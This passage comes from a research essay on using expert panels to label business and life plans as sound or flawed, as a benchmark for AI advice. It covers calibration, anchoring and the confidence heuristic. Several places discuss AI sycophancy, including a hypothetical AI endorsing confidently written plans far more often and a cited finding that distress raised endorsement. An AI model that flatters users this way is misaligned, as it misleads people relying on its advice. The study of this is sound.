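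| Canada, 1989–1993 | questionnaires and documents | any sales | 0.38 |
| Canada, 1994–2001 | questionnaires and documents | any sales | 0.15 |

The MIT figure is converted from the 3.8 percentage points. Both it and the Ghanaian figure are adjusted for other features of the ventures. The Canadian figures compare ideas rated A to C with those rated D or E.

Earlier screening probably explains some of the gap. The Canadian analysts accepted almost anyone who paid the fee, including people whose inventions could not work. The Nigerian judges saw plans only from applicants in the top quarter. The researchers' sample was even narrower, as it included only 199 of the 2,117 plans that the judges scored too low for the semi-finals. The plans with the highest scores won grants automatically, so they were missing from the non-winners.

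A narrower range of scores lowers correlations, just as it lowers an ICC. If screening halves the spread of scores, a correlation of 0.15 falls to about 0.08. Noise and screening together could therefore shrink a true correlation of 0.30 so much that a study of 1,050 firms would fail to detect it about a third of the time. But it would be surprising if chance hid the link for nearly every outcome in both groups. McKenzie and Sansone also looked for a stronger link among the lowest-scoring plans, some of which scored as low as 3 out of 100, and did not find one.

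How well experts can predict success also depends on the type of business. A summary of a medical device can describe a patent or a laboratory result, and Scott and colleagues found the clearest link between experts' judgements and later success for ventures with this kind of documented research. The success of a phone app depends more on whether people like it and how well the founders respond if they don't. A café is more like the app, because experts can check its rent and other costs on paper but can't check whether it will attract regular customers.

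Fafchamps and Woodruff's judges could meet the owners, and their overall scores correlated only moderately (0.47) with their scores for the written plans. Meeting the owners may be why they did better than the Nigerian judges, who had only written plans. It can't be the whole explanation, because the MIT mentors and Canadian analysts gave their verdicts without meeting anyone.

Grants can make experts' predictions look more accurate than they are. In Nigeria, 93.6% of the winners were running a business after three years, compared with 58.4% of the non-winners. High scores helped people win, so a researcher who pooled the two groups would find that high scorers were more likely to be running a business, and might credit the judges' insight for an effect of the grants. McKenzie and Sansone avoided this by analysing the groups separately. At MIT, founders never learned how many mentors had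 shown interest. In Ghana, high scores improved an owner's chance of free training, but the training did not raise growth.

The Canadian inventors did read their ratings, and a D might have persuaded some to give up on a good idea. Åstebro and Koehler cite an estimate that this effect was small, but the effect is still a reason to treat the 0.38 as an upper figure.

The remaining reason is luck, which would hide much of even a perfect panel's skill. Suppose that half of all café plans are sound, and that 60% of sound plans and 40% of flawed ones lead to a café that lasts three years. If a panel labelled every plan correctly, its favourites would survive 20 percentage points more often than the rest. If a panel of four mislabelled 23% of plans, as in the earlier calculation, the gap would be 11 points. Researchers would need about 670 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With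 140 plans, they would usually miss it and might wrongly conclude that the panel had no skill.

A weak link between panel labels and results therefore does not prove that the labels are wrong, but it leaves little positive evidence that they are right. Even if labels were assigned by coin toss, a researcher could claim that they measure soundness and that luck hides it. The case for a panel is strongest when experts can point to a specific flaw, such as a lease the owner can't end or a price below cost, because others can then check the reasoning without waiting three years for results.

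People who ask an AI system about opening a café have not been screened, so some of their plans will be much worse than anything the Nigerian judges read. The Ghanaian results suggest that a panel may identify those plans. The panel's label deserves the least trust when a plan looks reasonable on paper.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Weak validity would be less of a problem if experts knew which of their verdicts were likely to be wrong. Researchers could then ask experts how confident they are in each verdict and ignore the ones given with low confidence. This works only if experts are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when a well-calibrated expert is 80% confident, 80% of those verdicts are correct.

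The Brier score measures the quality of such forecasts. For *N* plans it is

B = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the probability the expert gave to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three consultants forecast whether ten cafés will still be open in three years, and six of them are.

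| Consultant's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
| 80% for five, of which four survive; 40% for five, of which two survive | 0.20 |

The first consultant expects all ten cafés to survive and is wrong about four. Each of those four adds 0.81 to the total, and each correct forecast adds 0.01. That total is worse than the score of someone who knows nothing and says 50% every time. The second consultant is perfectly calibrated but gives every café the same chance, which doesn't help a woman who wants to know about her own. The third is also calibrated and can tell stronger plans from weaker ones.

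The Brier score can be split to measure these two skills separately. It equals the calibration error, plus a term for how unpredictable the results are, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. For the first consultant this is 0.09 + 0.24 − 0, and for the third it is 0 + 0.24 − 0.04. Calibration error is easier to correct. If the first consultant's 90% forecasts consistently come true 60% of the time, researchers can read them as 60%, but no such adjustment can make the second consultant's forecasts distinguish between cafés.

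### How overconfident are the experts?

In *The nature of information and overconfidence on venture capitalists' decision making*, Zacharakis and Shepherd (2001) tested 51 venture capitalists, who invest in young companies for a living, and found significant overconfidence in 96% of them. They were particularly overconfident when they predicted that a venture would do very well or very badly, which are the predictions a researcher would be most tempted to trust.

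More information made the investors more confident but less accurate. Zacharakis and Shepherd suggest that extra facts complicate the decision, and that people believe they have weighed all the facts when they have used only a few. So a longer description of the café could make a panel more confident in its labels without making the labels better.

The more overconfident investors were also less accurate, with a strong correlation of 0.70 in magnitude. Part of this correlation may come from how overconfidence was measured. Researchers often calculate it as confidence minus accuracy, and if Zacharakis and Shepherd did so, the less accurate of two equally confident investors would automatically score as more overconfident.

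Knowing more about an industry does not reliably reduce overconfidence. *Strike a happy medium* (Singh, Aggarwal and Cojuharenco, 2015) found that, among venture capitalists investing in information technology, those with a moderate knowledge of the field were the least overconfident.

Åstebro and Koehler argue that the Canadian analysts were overconfident too, but the evidence is less direct because the analysts gave letter ratings rather than probabilities. The researchers therefore built a statistical model of how the 37 marks led to a rating of C or better, and treated the model's probability as the analyst's forecast that the idea would reach the market. Far fewer ideas reached the market than these forecasts implied, and the forecasts were also too extreme. The researchers think this happened because the analysts compared each invention with a few similar ones in their files and never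 asked how often inventions succeed in general.

However, the model's probability is the chance that an analyst would give a C or better, and an analyst who gave a C was not necessarily predicting success. A C meant that the inventor could go ahead with modest expectations. Before seeing any data on results, the centre's senior analyst said that the centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, and 11% actually reached the market. So the analysts had a fair idea of the overall odds. The study shows most clearly that a favourable rating should not be read as "will probably succeed".

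As a remedy, Åstebro and Koehler propose a table of past results. An inventor whose idea was rated B would see that 24% of earlier B-rated ideas had reached the market. This is an easy way to turn any expert's verdict into a probability, and the expert does not have to cooperate.

Correcting an expert's ratings with a table of past results works only while the expert keeps using the scale in the same way. Within the first period, forecasts from such a table have a Brier score of 0.071, clearly better than the 0.096 from giving every idea the average chance of 11%. If the centre had used the same table for the ideas of 1994–2001, it would have scored 0.080, compared with 0.079 for giving every idea 11%. The ratings had drifted so far that the table no longer improved the forecasts. Researchers who correct a panel's confidence with old data should check the correction on recent plans.

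### When expertise can be trusted

Not all experts are overconfident. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had spent his studying firefighters and nurses who made remarkably good snap judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they worked out when to expect overconfidence. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

They conclude that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that the signs an expert can see are reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had enough chances to learn those links, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A nurse in a ward for newborns can learn to recognise an infection before the blood test shows it, because infections produce early signs and the test soon shows whether she was right. A stock trader has no such signs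 to learn from, because any public clue to a share's future is already in its price.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, an investor may take a company's survival as evidence of her good judgment when her own money kept it in business.

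Experts cannot tell from their own confidence whether the two conditions hold. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could foresee how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but the feeling did not go away. He and Klein argue that confidence often comes from the consistency of the available information, even when that information is flimsy. If the site, menu and sales forecast in a café plan are consistent with each other, an expert is therefore likely to feel confident about the plan, even though the same optimistic person wrote all three parts.

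An investor on a panel meets neither condition well. The links between a plan and its success are weak, as the MIT and Nigerian results show, and she may wait years to learn whether a company succeeds. She also has very few successes to learn from. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) examined more than 100,000 people at American venture capital firms and found that fewer than 40% of those with any investments were ever credited with a successful one.

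There is more reason to trust a tax adviser, because tax rules are written down and the same questions come up every year. Whether the café's owner can deduct the cost of an espresso machine usually has a correct answer, and a client or colleague will often notice a mistake. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists accountants among those with genuine expertise. But the review lists auditors under both good and poor performance, because they are skilled with hard figures and less so with softer signs such as hints of fraud. A tax adviser might similarly know the rules perfectly and still be a poor judge of which deductions the authorities will challenge.

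A career coach probably does worse than either. When a client leaves a salaried job on the coach's advice, the result depends on the economy, the client's family and much else, and the coach may never hear about it. Pleased clients are more likely to get in touch. Nobody sees how life would have gone if the client had stayed. Shanteau's review does not cover coaches, but it lists personnel selectors and clinical psychologists, who do somewhat similar work, as poor performers.

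Even so, a coach who has read thousands of job applications and heard which ones led to interviews may be very good at improving a CV. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for being skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, and they regard it as the rule in most professions. People often can't tell which parts they are good at. Whether someone is an expert is therefore too broad a question for anyone assembling a panel, because the same person may deserve trust on the café's lease but not on its prospects.

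### Weighting a label by confidence

Suppose that one expert calls the café plan flawed and is 90% sure, while two others call it sound and are each 70% sure. A simple majority labels it sound. If all three are well calibrated and make their mistakes independently, and if the plan was as likely to be sound as flawed beforehand, the odds that it is flawed are

(0.9/0.1) / (0.7/0.3)² = 9/5.44 = 1.65,

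or a probability of 62%. The lone expert should win. But if that expert is right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, the odds fall to 1.5/5.44 = 0.28, a probability of 22%, and the majority should win after all. Weighting by confidence improves labels when the confident experts have earned their confidence. Otherwise it hands the decision to whoever is most sure of themselves, and among venture capitalists that says little about who is right.

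Researchers can test experts' confidence before relying on it by giving them cases with known answers. An expert who claims 90% confidence on 20 cases should get about 18 right. If the expert's true accuracy is 70%, they will get about 14 right, and a calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Twenty cases are enough to detect a gap that large, but not to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%.

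Finding suitable test cases is harder than doing the calculations. Old plans with known results can be used, but luck affects those results, so the test needs many more cases. Questions with definite answers, such as whether the lease allows the owner to leave early or whether the sales forecast covers the rent, make a cleaner test. However, passing it shows only that an expert is well calibrated on questions about leases and rent. Expertise can be fractionated, meaning that someone is skilled at some tasks in a field but not others, so it is unsafe to assume that the expert is also well calibrated on the overall verdict.

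The confidence experts report also depends on how the question is worded. An expert may be 95% sure that a café plan is sound but give the café only a 60% chance of lasting three years. If the question on the panel's form is just "How confident are you?", some experts will answer 95% and others 60% even though they agree completely, and any weights based on those answers will be meaningless.

Most panels can therefore make only limited use of experts' stated confidence. If an accountant is sure that a plan's figures don't add up, researchers can give that judgement extra weight, provided the accountant's confidence about similar figures has proved accurate before. Experts are unlikely to have such a record for overall verdicts on plans, so it is safer to weight those verdicts equally.

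## Does the planner's confidence influence the experts?

The woman who wants to open a café could introduce her plan with "I'm sure this will work" or "I wonder whether this could work". If experts rate the same plan higher when she sounds sure, their label depends partly on her manner. A sycophantic AI system may make the same mistake, and researchers who compare its ratings with the panel's would then conclude that it was behaving normally.

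A confident planner can influence a reader through her numbers, such as a forecast of 300 customers a day, and through her tone. Psychologists have studied the first effect as "anchoring" and the second as the "confidence heuristic".

### Anchoring on the planner's numbers

Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number or view on a later judgment. Northcraft and Neale demonstrated it in 1987 by having estate agents tour a house and then value it. The agents all received the same information except for the list price. EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* reports that agents who saw a list price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Raising the list price by $30,000 therefore raised the average valuation by $14,550, or 49% of the increase, a percentage psychologists call the anchoring index. In a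 later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* found an index of 67% for estate agents.

The agents may have been right to give the list price some weight, since it is a reasonable clue to a house's value. The German judges and prosecutors in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) had no such reason to use the number they were shown. They had 13 years' experience on average, and they read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. Those who saw the higher number still gave longer sentences.

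In a second version, junior lawyers set the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site. The index was about 50%, although 79% of the lawyers said the dice were irrelevant to their decision. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a similar result in which judges gave sentences almost eight months longer when a computer science student asked for 34 months instead of 12, an index of about 36%.

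*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews these experiments and also reports that experienced criminal lawyers felt more certain of their sentences than inexperienced ones, although the anchor influenced both groups about equally. In another experiment, participants could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but the prosecutor's number affected their sentences and the quality of the arguments did not. An expert might similarly notice that a sales forecast has poor support and still give an estimate close to it.

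How much this would distort a panel's labels depends on how anchoring works. One theory is that people who consider an anchor look for reasons why it might be right, and those reasons then come to mind more easily. In support of this, Englich and her colleagues found that participants who had rolled a high number recognised incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled a low one. Another theory is that the anchor changes only the number people choose to express their beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, consider the evidence for the two theories inconclusive.

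If the first theory is right, a forecast of 300 customers could make an expert think of the busy street and overlook the rival café opposite, which might change the verdict. If the second is right, the expert would give a higher sales estimate without thinking any better of the plan. An anchor also has less effect on estimates of a different kind of quantity from its own. For example, a suggested height for the Brandenburg Gate affects estimates of its width less than estimates of its height. The planner's forecast should therefore distort experts' sales estimates more than their overall verdicts.

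### How well anchoring replicates

Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for publication bias. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions and found average effects of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those without, though they saw signs of publication bias.

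The more surprising claims are less certain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds that random numbers have weak anchoring effects or none, so the dice experiment may not be typical. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and report that the early studies found stronger and more consistent effects than the later ones. Researchers also disagree about whether expertise reduces anchoring. Mayer, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, notes that some earlier studies found weaker anchoring in experts than in novices, some found similar levels, and others found stronger anchoring in experts.

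In *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates*, Diaz (1997) asked property appraisers to value a vacant piece of industrial land and gave some of them an anonymous expert's earlier estimate. Those appraisers' valuations moved towards the estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant. *How valuers use the value opinions of others* (1997) suggests that valuers may resist earlier estimates in areas they know and rely on them more when they are uncertain about the market.

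Experts on a café panel cannot look up what similar cafés nearby sold last month, and the planner's forecast seems more relevant than a roll of the dice. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that anchors had less influence when they were less informative. A forecast from someone who appears to have studied the street is therefore likely to influence the experts more than a random number would. However, false precision may not help the planner. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that very exact prices, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts.

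### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

The confidence heuristic is to take a speaker's confidence as a sign that the speaker knows something. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain why this is often sensible. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and only one has heard anything about the options, the other does well to follow the friend who sounds sure. The heuristic relies on both people wanting the same outcome, so it shouldn't extend to a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last five more years.

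Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic on pairs of students, who had to match a police-style portrait to one of nine photographs. One student had a good likeness of the target and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's portrait. Both earned the most if they agreed on the right face, and nothing if they chose different faces. Students with the good likeness were more confident (70 against 57 on a 100-point scale) and won their partners over on 61% of trials, against 32% for those with the poor one. In an easier task with geometric shapes, the persuasion rates were 86% and 8%. A further experiment found similar effects face to face and by instant message, so a planner's confidence probably influences experts even when the plan is in writing.

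These results are also the best argument for letting confidence count. The better-informed students were more confident, and their partners usually gained by listening to them. A woman who has managed a café for ten years will probably write about one with more confidence than a woman who has never worked in one, so an expert can learn something about a planner's experience from how confidently she writes. Confidence may also indicate persistence. If the café loses money in its first winter, an owner who doubted the plan from the start may give up sooner.

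However, the students' confidence came from evidence the researchers gave them, while a planner's may come from temperament or wishful thinking. The researchers also didn't vary confidence while keeping the evidence fixed. Students could describe the face in front of them, down to the ears and eyebrows, and those details may partly explain why they were persuasive.

Confidence is also easy to imitate. Suppose that half of all café plans are sound, and that 60% of people with sound plans and 40% of people with flawed ones write confidently. A confidently written plan then has a 60% chance of being sound. If people start asking an AI system to polish their plans, the shares who write confidently might rise to 90% and 85%, and a confidently written plan would have only a 51% chance of being sound (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85)). Confident writing would then be almost useless as a sign of a sound plan,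 but experts who had learned to rely on it might not notice.

### Passion in founders' pitches

Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, found that startups whose founders made warmer, more passionate pitches were more likely to get funding from investors but did worse afterwards. They collected more than 1,000 short videos that founders had submitted to five large American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. They used software to score the founders' faces, voices and words, then combined the scores into one measure of positivity. Pitches one standard deviation more positive were about three percentage points more likely to be funded, a 35% increase on a base of roughly 8.5%. The link hardly changed when they allowed for the founders' education, work history and startup experience.

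Hu and Ma could track later performance only for startups that received funding. If investors gave passion exactly the weight it deserved, a passionate founder and a reserved one who both just qualified for funding would have equally good prospects, because the reserved founder would have had to be better in other ways. So finding no link between passion and later success among funded startups would not prove that investors had made a mistake. But many of the positive features were associated with worse performance, which suggests that investors gave passion too much weight. Hu and Ma do not claim that passion itself harmed the companies.

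They also ran an experiment in which business students watched ten of the pitches, chose which startups to invest in, and estimated each one's chance of success. The students favoured the more positive pitches, mostly because they wrongly believed that those startups were more likely to succeed. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the link between delivery and investment to these mistaken beliefs and 18% to taste. Telling experts to disregard whether they like a planner may therefore not help much, since most of the students' bias came from their beliefs about the business.

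Delivery also counted differently for men and women. In single-gender teams, the penalty for a less positive delivery was nine times as large for women as for men. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery affected funding.

Positivity is different from confidence, since a founder can be warm but openly unsure, or cold but certain. VoxEU's *Persuading investors*, a summary of the research, reports that teams were less likely to get funding if they talked about their own ability or competitiveness, which is closer to what people usually mean by sounding confident. Enthusiasm can also backfire. National Mortgage Professional's *Entrepreneurs Should Emphasize Expertise Over Enthusiasm* describes research in which 1,811 potential investors watched 182 videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and 273 other people saw an actor give the same pitch with or without enthusiasm. Dong Liu, one of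 the researchers, explains that viewers doubt a presentation when they think the enthusiasm is meant to impress them.

The evidence on founders therefore suggests that delivery affects investors' decisions and sometimes makes them worse, but that a more confident pitch isn't always more persuasive. Most of this evidence also comes from videos, which show facial expressions that a panel reading plans on paper doesn't see.

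### Business plans written by an AI system

For an experiment, Csaszar and colleagues took ten applications to a European accelerator, five accepted and five rejected. For each one, they gave the AI model GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem and asked it to write the rest of the plan, covering the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They then recruited 250 Americans with investment experience and had each of them rate all ten businesses. For each business, investors were randomly shown either the founder's plan or the AI's, without a label saying which it was.

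The investors rated the AI versions 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. They recommended accepting 57% of the founders' versions, and the acceptance rate for the AI versions was five percentage points higher. The AI versions scored 0.29 standard deviations higher for plans that the accelerator had rejected, and the same as the founders' versions for plans it had accepted.

The researchers didn't want investors to simply reward better writing, so they first had an AI model correct the grammar and spelling in the founders' versions. This fixed errors but left differences in tone, structure and emphasis. For example, a grammar check would leave "we hope to reach some local shops" unchanged, even though "we will launch with local shops" sounds like a better plan.

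Csaszar and colleagues also point out that the AI versions scored higher on qualities other than writing, such as viability and the execution plan. But a reader impressed by fluent prose may give higher marks for everything, including viability. The advantage among rejected plans doesn't show whether ideas or prose raised the scores either, because those founders may have had weaker ideas, weaker prose or both, and GPT-3.5 replaced the two together. The experiment shows that an AI system can write plans that investors prefer, but it can't show whether the businesses would be better.

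### A test with three versions

To find out how much confidence matters on its own, researchers would have to change a plan's tone and nothing else. They could write each plan in three versions:

- **Hesitant:** "I counted about 900 people passing on a Saturday. I think I might perhaps get 200 customers a day."
- **Neutral:** "I counted about 900 people passing on a Saturday. I estimate 200 customers a day."
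- **Confident:** "I counted about 900 people passing on a Saturday. I will easily get 200 customers a day."

Every version gives the same count and forecast, so a reader can check the reasoning equally well in each. Before the experiment, a few people outside the panel should confirm that the versions contain the same facts and differ in how sure they sound. The hesitant version must not sound distressed, because Shin and colleagues found that distress alone raised AI systems' endorsement.

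Suppose that 60 experts each read 30 plans, ten in each version, and nobody sees the same plan twice. The researchers assign the versions at random but balance them, so that 20 experts read each version of each plan. Differences in strictness then cancel out, since every expert contributes equally to all three versions. The shift for the confident version is

shift = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *n*)

where *N* is the number of plans, and *c* and *n* are the shares of experts who call a plan sound in its confident and neutral versions. The same formula gives the shift for the hesitant version. This design produces 600 verdicts per version, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of eight percentage points.

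The AI system should judge the same versions and answer the same question. Researchers can show it all three versions of every plan, as long as each one gets a fresh conversation, and they should repeat each run several times because its answers vary. The results might look like this:

| | Hesitant | Neutral | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call the plan sound | 34% | 40% | 48% |
| AI system endorses the plan | 55% | 60% | 78% |

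A confident tone raises the experts' approval by eight points and the AI system's by 18. A hesitant tone lowers both by about the same amount. The invented figures also show how a biased panel could make an AI system look better than it is. On the confident versions, the AI system endorses 30 points more plans than the experts who read those versions call sound. The gap grows to 38 points when the comparison is with experts who read neutral versions of the same plans, because they call only 40% of them sound.

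If the AI system and the experts shifted equally, neither would necessarily be right. The researchers chose the tone at random, so in this test it carries no information about the plan. An expert who responds to it may be following a habit that works reasonably well with real planners, whose confidence sometimes reflects what they know. The test measures how strongly experts respond to confidence, but to decide how strongly they should respond, researchers would also need to know how often confident planners have better plans.

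### Taking the confidence out

The simplest remedy is to have someone rewrite every plan in the same neutral style before the experts see it, much as MIT's staff wrote standard summaries for its mentors. For example, "I'm certain I'll get 200 customers a day" becomes "The planner estimates 200 customers a day and gives no basis for the figure." This removes the confident tone and makes the missing evidence easier to see.

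Rewriting can also remove signs of competence. A planner who worries that the kitchen's extractor fan may need a permit sounds hesitant, but she has noticed a problem that a beginner would miss. The rewriter should keep specific doubts and cut only general assurances and apologies. An AI system could rewrite plans cheaply, but it might also fill gaps in a weak plan, as GPT-3.5 did when Csaszar and colleagues asked it to. A second person should therefore compare the facts in the original and the rewrite.

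Removing names, as the organisers did in Nigeria, makes it harder for experts to favour people like themselves or to judge men and women by different standards. But it also means the experts can't look up the planner's record. Researchers can replace the name with relevant facts, such as eight years as a café manager, though some of those facts may still reveal who the planner is.

Researchers can easily cut self-assessments such as "I'm a natural leader", but cutting everything the planner writes about herself is riskier, because the experts need to know her savings and goals. If the experts also want to judge her persistence, researchers can ask her how many months she could go without pay and what she did when an earlier project went badly. Her answers would be more useful than a claim that she never gives up.

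Neutral wording doesn't reduce anchoring, because experts still see the forecast of 200 customers, which they need to check the plan. Paying them for accuracy may not help either. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links incentives to weaker anchoring, but *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which tested incentives experimentally, found little or no effect. Changing the order in which experts see information looks more promising. Englich reports that the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect when participants saw the defence's one-month demand first. Experts could estimate the café's customers from the site and the count of passers-by before they see the planner's figure, though their own estimate may become an anchor.

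Researchers can check whether neutral rewriting removes too much by giving half of the panel the original plans and the other half the rewritten ones. When the two halves disagree about a plan, the researchers can ask the experts who read the original which facts influenced them. If an expert mentions a fact that the rewrite left out, such as an extractor fan, the rewriter should put it back. If the expert can cite only how sure the planner sounded, the neutral version gives the better label.

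## What counts as a flaw in a plan for someone's own life?

A 45-year-old nurse plans to leave her job, move to a cheaper country and live on her savings while she writes a novel. One expert warns that her visa will run out after a year. Another thinks that nobody should give up a secure job at 45 to write fiction. Both label the plan flawed, but only the first has found an error. The second is expressing a preference that the nurse doesn't share.

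Experts who judge café plans can usually assume that the owner wants the café to at least cover its costs. Plans for someone's own life have no such standard goal, and an expert who isn't told the planner's goals may judge the plan by the expert's own.

### The parts of the nurse's plan

Suppose the nurse has $90,000 and expects to spend $2,500 a month, so her money would last three years. She believes her visa lets her stay that long. She expects to finish the novel in two years and hopes to sell it for $20,000. If no publisher wants it, she will go back to nursing. She says she would rather be poorer in old age than never have tried.

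Her plan includes factual claims, such as the terms of the visa and the cost of living, and forecasts, such as how long the book will take and what it will earn. It also makes assumptions about how to achieve her goals, such as that moving abroad will give her more time to write than working part-time at home would. The rest is the goals themselves. She wants to write a novel and would accept a poorer old age in return.

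Experts can help with every part of the plan except its goals. An immigration lawyer can check the visa, a novelist can say whether two years is realistic for a beginner, and a hospital manager knows how easily nurses return after a long break. Experts were poor at predicting which businesses would succeed, so their forecasts deserve less trust than their facts, but they probably still know more about these questions than the nurse does.

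None of the experts has special knowledge of how much the novel matters to her. A counsellor who has watched many clients regret such a move can help predict how the nurse will feel, but that evidence doesn't show that she is wrong to care more about writing than about her pension. There is also a moral reason to leave that choice to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Akhlaghi argues that people have a duty not to interfere when others freely choose an experience that will change who they are. Telling the nurse about the visa rules hardly counts as interference, since it helps her do what she has chosen.

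"Flawed" therefore has to mean flawed by her goals, and how much a fact matters depends on the goal. A literary agent's warning that few first novels sell is bad news for a woman who needs the $20,000 to pay her rent. This nurse has budgeted without that money and mainly wants to write the book, so the warning is worth hearing but isn't a reason to stay at home.

### Sorting the objections

Researchers can build this distinction into the form experts fill in. The planner's goals go at the top, preferably in words she has confirmed. Each expert then lists objections separately and marks whether each concerns a fact, a forecast, the means or a value. Only the first three kinds can count as flaws in the plan.

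| Objection to the nurse's plan | Mark | Can it make the plan flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| The visa lasts one year, not three | fact | yes |
| She will spend about $3,600 a month, not $2,500 | forecast | yes |
| Her nursing registration will lapse, so she can't rely on going straight back to work | means | yes |
| A secure job matters more than a novel | value | no |

Even a relevant objection doesn't always make the plan flawed. At $3,600 a month, her savings would last 25 months instead of 36, which is just enough if the novel takes two years, as estimated, but not if it takes three. The visa error is more serious because it would end her stay halfway through the draft. She could fix this by choosing another visa or country, but she should do so before she leaves.

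Many objections mix a fact with a value. An expert who says "She'll be poor when she retires" might be claiming that three years without contributions will cut the planner's pension by $300 a month, and also judging that this is too much to give up. To separate the two, researchers can ask the expert to suppose that the planner knows the figure and accepts the loss. If the expert would then withdraw the objection, it was about the planner not knowing the figure. If not, at least part of it is about values.

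"She'll regret it" is harder to classify. It looks like a forecast, but some experts will write it about any choice they dislike. The form can include a question about the evidence for the forecast. If an expert has known ten people who made a similar move, and seven of them came home unhappy, others can weigh that. If the expert can only say that people in their forties need security, the objection belongs in the value category.

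Some plans need a third label because they are sound under some reasonable values and flawed under others. If the nurse had never said how she felt about a poorer old age, the experts could agree on every fact and forecast and still have no basis for a verdict. They should then label the plan "depends on values" and write down the condition, such as "sound if she could accept coming home at 48 with no savings". Requiring a written condition discourages experts from using the label just because a plan is hard to judge. An expert who is unsure about the visa, for example, should say so instead of using this label.

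An AI system that reads such a plan should ask the nurse about her savings or make its advice conditional on the answer. Researchers can count how often it does so. They should exclude these plans from the endorsement rates for sound and flawed plans, since neither label fits.

### Risk, other people and false beliefs

Stating the planner's goals doesn't settle how much risk she should take. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) describe someone who has never eaten durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and reads that half the people who try it quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. They think it plausible that a person who dislikes risk should refuse the fruit and a person who enjoys risk should try it, although both have the same evidence.

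Two nurses with the same one-in-three chance of finishing and selling a novel could reasonably make opposite choices about whether to try. But a planner who says she doesn't mind risk may believe her chances are nine in ten. Researchers can ask her for the lowest chance of success at which she would still go ahead. If she answers "one in two" and the experts agree that her chance is one in three, the plan is flawed by her own standard. The plan meets her standard if she answers "one in ten", even if the experts consider her reckless.

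Harm to other people is harder to classify. Suppose the nurse's father, who is 80, relies on her to take him to hospital appointments. If she wants him to be looked after and has arranged nothing, the plan fails one of her own goals, and experts can object to the means. If she doesn't care, the plan may serve her goals and still wrong him. A label based only on her goals would not record this, so the form needs a separate box for serious harm to others. Researchers should also report an AI system's endorsements of harmful plans separately, because endorsing one is a moral fault, unlike overlooking a visa rule. The Reddit verdicts that Cheng and colleagues used as labels mostly concern moral faults.

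An objection about harm often has a practical counterpart. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user whose daughter became ill after a landlord ignored black mould. The user wants to destroy the landlord's ratings by posting from several accounts. The paper recommends a reply that accepts the wish to warn other tenants but objects to the fake reviews, and adds that one honest, documented review would be more credible and carry less legal risk. Those advantages give even a user who doesn't care about the landlord a reason to reconsider.

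Goals can also rest on false beliefs. Suppose the nurse mainly wants to stop working nights, and has decided to write a novel because she thinks most published novelists live on their royalties. The novel is then a means to an easier life, and an expert can point out that her belief about royalties is false. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) borrows a similar case from Weirich's work on decision theory, in which someone takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. The choice is irrational even though it follows from what the traveller believes and wants.

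The panel can usefully ask whether the planner would still want the goal if she knew the truth. If the nurse would write the novel anyway, her mistake about royalties affects her budget but not her goal. Experts should ask her when possible, but they will sometimes have to guess.

### Choices that change what a person wants

The labelling scheme assumes that the nurse knows what she wants. Paul's main argument is that people facing some of life's largest choices don't know what they want. Her main example is having a first child. People normally decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, and she argues that nobody can choose rationally this way.

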